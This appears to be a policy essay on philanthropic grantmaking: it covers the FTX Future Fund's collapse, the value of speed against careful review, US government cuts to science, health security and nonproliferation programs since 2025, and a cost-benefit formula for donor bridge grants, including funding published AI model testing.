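The largest experiment in fast giving in these fields ended badly. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on AI safety, biosecurity and other long-term problems. The fund aimed to answer most applicants to its first open call within two weeks, and gave more than 100 outside people budgets for recommending grants. In about four months it made 262 grants and investments worth some $132 million.

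In November 2022 FTX collapsed, and its customers could not get their money back. The fund's staff resigned, warning that many promised grants would never be paid. Grantees who had been paid might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover gifts the company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, if it was insolvent or meant to defraud its creditors. A charity that accepted such a gift in good faith may still have to return it, because it gave nothing of equal value in exchange. Effective Ventures, a group of charities in the effective altruism movement, agreed to hand back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, returned $1.25 million.

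A slower fund with the same donor would have failed too, since the fraud was at the exchange. But because the fund moved quickly, it gave more money to more recipients before the collapse, many of them individuals or new groups with no reserves to repay it. A grantee with two weeks to accept a large gift is also unlikely to check whether the donor is solvent.

### Thin review and duplicated work

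Fast Grants had 20 reviewers, who each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on a shared pool of more than 6,000 applications. That averages four to eight minutes of reviewer time per application. At least three reviewers read every application that won money, so the weakest applications must have received much less time. The founders believe more time would have changed few decisions, but nobody tested this by having a second panel review the same applications more slowly.

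Funders who decide in days also have little time to find out what others are funding. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers around the world started hundreds of small drug trials, many testing the same few drugs. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration found in 2021 that only about 5 percent of the treatment groups they examined belonged to trials that were randomized and large enough to give a useful answer. Britain's publicly funded RECOVERY trial enrolled patients from hospitals across the country in a single study. It began in March 2020 and had shown by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Manifund reduces the risk of duplication by publishing its grants, which costs little and doesn't slow anyone down.

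### When a quick decision is worth having

Whether careful review is worth the wait depends on how fast a project loses value. If it loses a fraction d of its remaining value each month and review takes m months, then review pays only if it makes the average funded project better by at least this factor:

required improvement = 1 / (1 − d)^m

In the first weeks of an epidemic, a project might lose 20 percent of its value each month. A six-month review would then have to make the chosen projects 3.8 times as good to make up for the delay, which would be hard for any committee. For a study of treaty verification that loses 1 percent a month, a 6 percent improvement is enough. Most nuclear policy research and most work on controlling future AI systems are closer to the second case, although faster AI progress increases the monthly loss for the AI work.

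Speed is also easier to justify for small grants. A donor can tolerate a mistaken award of $190,000, but few would want to approve $160 million after eight minutes' reading. NTI moved quickly on Vinča despite the grant's size, $5 million, but it already knew the site and a government was asking for an answer within a week. Speed helps little where a regulator, an ethics board or a company has to give permission, as the Seattle researchers found, or where the money would go to an organisation that still has to hire its staff.

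Governments can match much of the donors' speed by setting money aside in advance. Congress could give CAISI a small reserve, like the CDC's, for investigating serious AI incidents, and creating it would take only one pass through the budget cycle. Until then, donors are better placed to pay for the first days of an investigation. METR and Redwood relied on about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's own models to examine the Hugging Face break-in. A donor who could approve that sum overnight might have paid for other companies' models to check the results, though OpenAI would still have decided what the investigators could see.

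## Should donors replace government programs that are cut?

Speed matters when a government drops a program, because the staff may find other jobs within weeks. Since January 2025 the US government has put many programs at risk, and donors have had to decide which ones to fund. A reported cut can be a budget request, which changes nothing unless Congress agrees; an order, which takes effect at once but may not survive a lawsuit; or a law.

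### Cuts by order

The administration made its largest cuts without waiting for Congress. In early 2025 it dismantled USAID, the US foreign aid agency, and ended multiyear awards worth more than $76.5 billion, nearly half the agency's total, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. Some of that money paid for global health security, which includes laboratories, disease tracking and other defenses against outbreaks in poorer countries.

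The US health department said it would shrink from 82,000 staff to 62,000. *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller 2025) reports that the CDC lost at least 430 posts in global epidemiology and surveillance in the first quarter of 2025. That August, Health Secretary Kennedy withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on vaccines that use mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The department also tried to take back $11.4 billion in COVID-19 money from state and local health agencies and other bodies. Minnesota's health department would have lost $226 million and 170 posts. A federal judge blocked the move for the states that sued.

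The administration reversed some of its own orders. On 13 February 2025 it fired about 300 NNSA employees, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (2025). Late the next evening the agency's acting head rescinded all but 28 of the dismissals, CBS News reported. Other orders seem to have stalled. Officials planned to merge BARDA into another research agency and put its parent, ASPR, under the CDC, but in July 2026 ASPR was still publishing its own budget estimates, which included BARDA.

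The State Department planned to merge its arms control and nonproliferation offices and cut its US-based staff by 15 percent (Kimball, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, 2025). The reorganization removed 1,680 positions across the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026).

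### What Congress restored

For fiscal 2026 the president asked for deep cuts to American science agencies, and Congress rejected most of them.

| Agency | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $27.9 billion | $48.7 billion | About $41 billion |
| NSF | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | About $4.0 billion |
| NIST | $833 million | $1.85 billion | About $800 million |

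The NIH figures for 2026 come from BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026). The NIH request for 2027 and the NSF and NIST figures come from *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* (2026), published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME puts the NIH's 2026 budget about $1 billion lower than BioCentury does, a small difference compared with a proposed cut of more than $20 billion.

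AI research did better than these agency totals suggest. The 2027 request would take $993 million from NIST but keep money for AI research at key agencies, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). It would also more than double CAISI's budget. The danger to AI work at NSF and NIST is mostly indirect, because if either agency lost half its money, it would have fewer people to run any program, including those the White House supports.

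Congress made cuts of its own. In March 2025 it moved $185 million, or 7.2 percent, from NNSA's nonproliferation account to weapons, according to *Congress Cuts NNSA Nonproliferation Budget* (Liang 2025). The 2026 law cut the account slightly further. Congress also cut global health security funding by 12 percent, from $700 million in 2025 to $616 million in 2026, but cut global health funding as a whole by only 1 percent, to $9.42 billion.

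The size of a cut depends on the starting point used. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026* puts funding under that law, which covers diplomacy and foreign aid, 16 percent below the 2025 level. Congressional Research Service figures show a fall of 3.5 percent, because they subtract from the 2025 level the money that Congress took back during that year.

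For 2027 the president requested $5.12 billion for global health, and in July the House passed a bill with $8.88 billion. Neither specified an amount for health security. On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft with $4.6 billion more for global health than the president's request. The House and Senate bills have not become law. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* reports that while the current stopgap funding law lasts, the White House can't apply a proposed rule on how agencies award grants, which critics say would put politics ahead of merit.

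### Restored money that agencies don't spend

A restored budget doesn't always revive a program. In 2026 Kennedy was holding up money that Congress had approved for the vaccine fund Gavi, and House members of both parties were trying to free it, according to RESULTS's *House protects global health and education funding in FY27 bill*. American money for CEPI also went unpaid. First Focus on Children, an advocacy group, welcomed the 2026 aid budget but reported that programs for orphans and vulnerable children under PEPFAR, the American HIV program, were still gone.

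The people who ran the programs are often gone too. Congress provided $1.57 billion for USAID's operating expenses in 2025 and $112 million in 2026. The State Department hired about 400 people to take over some of the agency's work, and they can write only a limited number of contracts.

Nuclear inspectors may face similar funding limits. In October 2026 the administration was reportedly restricting money for two international agencies that verify weapons controls (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*), even though the State Department had described their work as serving American security.

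Instructions accompanying the Senate's draft health bill for 2027 would require agencies to make a monthly list of grant renewals that were more than 14 days late. The list would help donors, who now have to find out from grantees whether public money is delayed or gone.

### What foundations said and did

Foundations said from the start that they couldn't replace the government programs. By March 2025 Bill Gates had reportedly warned the administration that his foundation could not fill the gaps (Rogelberg, 2025, *Bill Gates reportedly warned Trump his foundation won't be able to fund*). Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, repeated the point that September (Semafor, *Child mortality at risk of rising in 2025 for first time*). In February 2026 he said that "our role has never been to be a gap filler" (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026, *Gates CEO*). The foundation will spend $9 billion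 in 2026, as it has planned since 2022.

The Gates Foundation did fill one gap, though. For 40 years USAID had paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview households in poorer countries about births, deaths and illness. The administration ended a $236.8 million contract that was to run from 2024 to 2029, and more than two dozen surveys stopped. Gates gave $39 million over three years and Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $4 million. By May 2026 the program had released six datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026).

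The two gifts come to 18 percent of the cancelled contract, so the program they saved is smaller. Some countries are still looking for money, few other donors have joined, and the Gates grant ends in 2028. Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation said he didn't know what would follow.

Other donors mostly chose direct aid. GiveWell made 25 grants worth about $53 million in response to the cuts, 13 percent of its giving for 2025. Some were guarantees, under which GiveWell would pay only if the expected public money didn't arrive. Project Resource Optimization (PRO), a team that included former USAID staff, listed cancelled projects that saved lives cheaply and looked for donors to fund them. By September 2025, PRO had raised more than $110 million to keep about 80 of the projects going for another 12 months, according to *PRO Initiative Reaches Funding Milestone for about 80 Projects and $110M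 raised* (2025) from the Center for Global Development, the Washington think tank that hosted the team.

When the money came in, PRO forecast that its projects would reach 41 million people, most of them through basic health services. That is about $2.70 a person, so the help must often have been slight. Even if none of these sums overlap, the surveys, GiveWell's grants and PRO's projects total $206 million, under 0.3 percent of the value of the awards the administration ended.

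### Teams, seasons and small sums

A good bridge grant protects something the government could not quickly replace. When NNSA fired staff, Jill Hruby, who had run the agency under President Biden, told Fortune (2025) that such jobs typically require high-level clearances and training that can take 18 months or longer. She doubted that those fired would ever return to government. The Center for Global Development likewise expects the way USAID was closed to permanently damage aid delivery, even if budgets recover.

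Data can be just as hard to replace. The household surveys supply 57 percent of the data on deaths of children under five that the UN uses in its population estimates for the least developed countries. Mothers can still report in a later survey that a child died in 2025, but survey workers can't go back to weigh children or test them for malaria in that year.

Some work is also seasonal. In several African countries, health workers give young children preventive malaria drugs during the rainy months, and they have to order drugs and plan routes well beforehand. GiveWell reasoned in 2025 that without these preparations, the campaigns could not run even if American funding returned by June. It kept the delivery teams in place, and by its own account, its guarantees helped campaigns in six countries stay on schedule until the US government restored its funding. This is the clearest case of temporary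 donor support lasting until government funding returned.

Bridges can also be cheap. PRO's projects cost an average of about $1.4 million each, and their staff, offices and records already existed.

### Size and opportunity cost

No group of foundations could replace all the public money. American foundations gave about $6 billion a year for work in developing countries between 2016 and 2019, while the administration's proposed and enacted cuts to the main foreign aid accounts totaled about $8.3 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *Foundations in a World of Falling Aid Flows*. The foundation figure is out of date and too low, but foundations would still have to drop nearly everything else they fund to cover the cuts.

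The mismatch between government cuts and private giving is worse in the smaller fields. The $185 million that Congress moved out of nonproliferation in March 2025 is about four times Toma's estimate of annual private giving for nuclear security. The president's proposed $4.75 billion cut to NSF for 2027 is about three times what private donors expect to spend on AI safety in 2026.

Money donors spend replacing a cut program also comes out of their other work. If a nuclear funder spent $5 million to keep a government training course open, that money would no longer support unofficial talks with Chinese experts or criticism of a missile program, and nobody else would take over that work.

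Replacing some government programs takes more than money, even when donors could afford it. A very large foundation could provide $500 million for BARDA's mRNA projects, but a donor who paid for the trials could end up with a working vaccine that no government had agreed to buy.

### Whether a rescue makes the cut permanent

Many donors worry that if they rescue a program, legislators will feel free to stop funding it. Nobody seems to have tested this on the cuts since 2025, and there is little evidence so far. Congress kept 99 percent of the global health budget in early 2026, months after PRO had announced its rescue, so private help did not give legislators an excuse to cut the total. But $206 million may have been too little for them to notice.

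Individual programs are more informative. The United States restored its funding for the malaria campaigns after a private guarantee, but it has not restored funding for the household surveys, nearly two years after the cut. That might be because Gates is paying for them, but the closure of the agency that ran the contract is enough to explain it. PEPFAR's programs for orphans were not restored either, and presumably no private donor had taken them over at anything like their old size. Congress and the administration can abandon a program even when no foundation replaces the money.

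A better test would compare rescued projects with similar ones that found no donor. Every project on PRO's first list got money, so the comparison group would have to be cancelled projects that narrowly missed the list. A researcher would then check which projects in each group the US government was funding again by 2028.

Until someone does that, donors can reduce the risk by the way they give. Mark Mather of PRB, a population research group, argues that public money is most likely to return if someone has documented the cost, the infrastructure is ready and politicians want the program. Bridge funding can meet the first two conditions. A fixed end date also makes it harder for officials to assume that the donor will pay forever.

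When the government may still fund a program, a donor can guarantee the money, paying only if the government does not. This is cheaper on average than a grant. If there is a 70 percent chance that the government pays, a $10 million guarantee costs the donor $3 million on average. But the donor has to keep the full $10 million available, and officials who learn of the guarantee may feel less urgency about paying.

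### A rule for bridge grants

A donor should first ask whether a private group can do the work. If the work depends on legal powers or secret data, a grant can at most preserve staff and records until the government resumes it. For example, no foundation could have kept NNSA's dismissed staff working on warheads.

If a private group can do it, the donor can compare what a bridge gains with what it costs:

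net gain = W + p × R − m × B − f × V

W is the good the program does during the bridge, which is lost if the donor waits. R is the cost of rebuilding the program after a gap, and p is the chance that public money returns. B is the price of the bridge, and m is the good a dollar does in the donor's other grants. V is the value of having the public program back, and f is how much the rescue lowers the chance that it comes back. All of these except B are guesses, but writing them down shows which guess matters to the decision.

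Suppose the government stops funding a network of laboratories that detects new diseases abroad. Each year the network costs $10 million and does $15 million of good. For $4 million a year, a donor can keep the main laboratories and the database running, which preserves a third of the good. Over two years, the donor would spend $8 million (B) and preserve $10 million of good (W). Rebuilding the network from nothing would cost $12 million, and there is a 50 percent chance that public funding returns. The donor's other grants do $1.50 of good per dollar.

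net gain = 10 + 0.5 × 12 − 1.5 × 8 = $4 million, if f is zero

If the chance of public money were below about 17 percent, the donor's other grants would do more good than the bridge. At 50 percent, this donor should pay for two years but should not fund the network permanently. The bridge might also make public money less likely. If the restored network would run for five years and do $5 million more good each year than it cost, V is $25 million. The bridge is then no longer worthwhile if it lowers the chance of public money by more than 16 points, from 50 percent to below 34.

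An even chance is a reasonable guess for real surveillance abroad. Congress still provided $616 million for global health security in 2026, but neither the 2027 request nor the House bill specifies an amount. Laboratories also need the host government's permission, which a foundation can usually get. Inside the United States, state laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to health departments, and a private network could not require this. A donor there would do better to pay for equipment or analysis than to run the reporting system.

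### A nonproliferation center and published AI tests

A university center that studies the spread of nuclear weapons can do most of its work without legal powers or secret data. Analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey helped find China's missile silos. The center is the largest American nongovernmental organization devoted only to nonproliferation research and training, according to its *CNS Expands with New Vermont Office* (2025). About 125 of its former students have served as delegates to treaty discussions, according to Carnegie Corporation's *For core support to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies* (2024). Carnegie's 30-month grant to the center began in September 2024 and ends in March 2027.

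Suppose such a center lost a federal contract worth $2 million a year. Waiting would do little harm at first, since most of its research loses value slowly. But rebuilding would be expensive, because an analyst who reads Chinese and understands missile bases may take years to train. NNSA's nonproliferation account has shrunk for two years in a row, so the federal money may well not return. A donor should therefore assume that supporting the center would be a lasting commitment. Replacing the full contract would take about 4 percent of Toma's estimate of all private nuclear giving, so it would be wiser to keep only the best team. Training that the government bought for its own officials can lapse until the government wants it again.

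Published testing of AI models is an unusual case because CAISI has kept its budget but lost its permission to publish. Outside groups can test any model that is available to the public, and several already employ staff who can do this, so rebuilding would cost little. Waiting would waste much of the value of testing, since developers replace their models within months and findings about a retired model help hardly anyone. In the formula, W is large and R is small, so a donor can decide without guessing when CAISI will publish again.

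A grant of $3 million a year would equal more than a quarter of CAISI's current budget and could pay for a regular series of public reports. It would not replace the classified cyberattack tests, and groups that want to test unreleased models would still need the companies' permission. Donor-funded reports could reduce the pressure on officials to let CAISI publish, but this risk is probably small, because senators who want CAISI's reports back could cite the donor-funded ones as proof that such findings can be made public safely.
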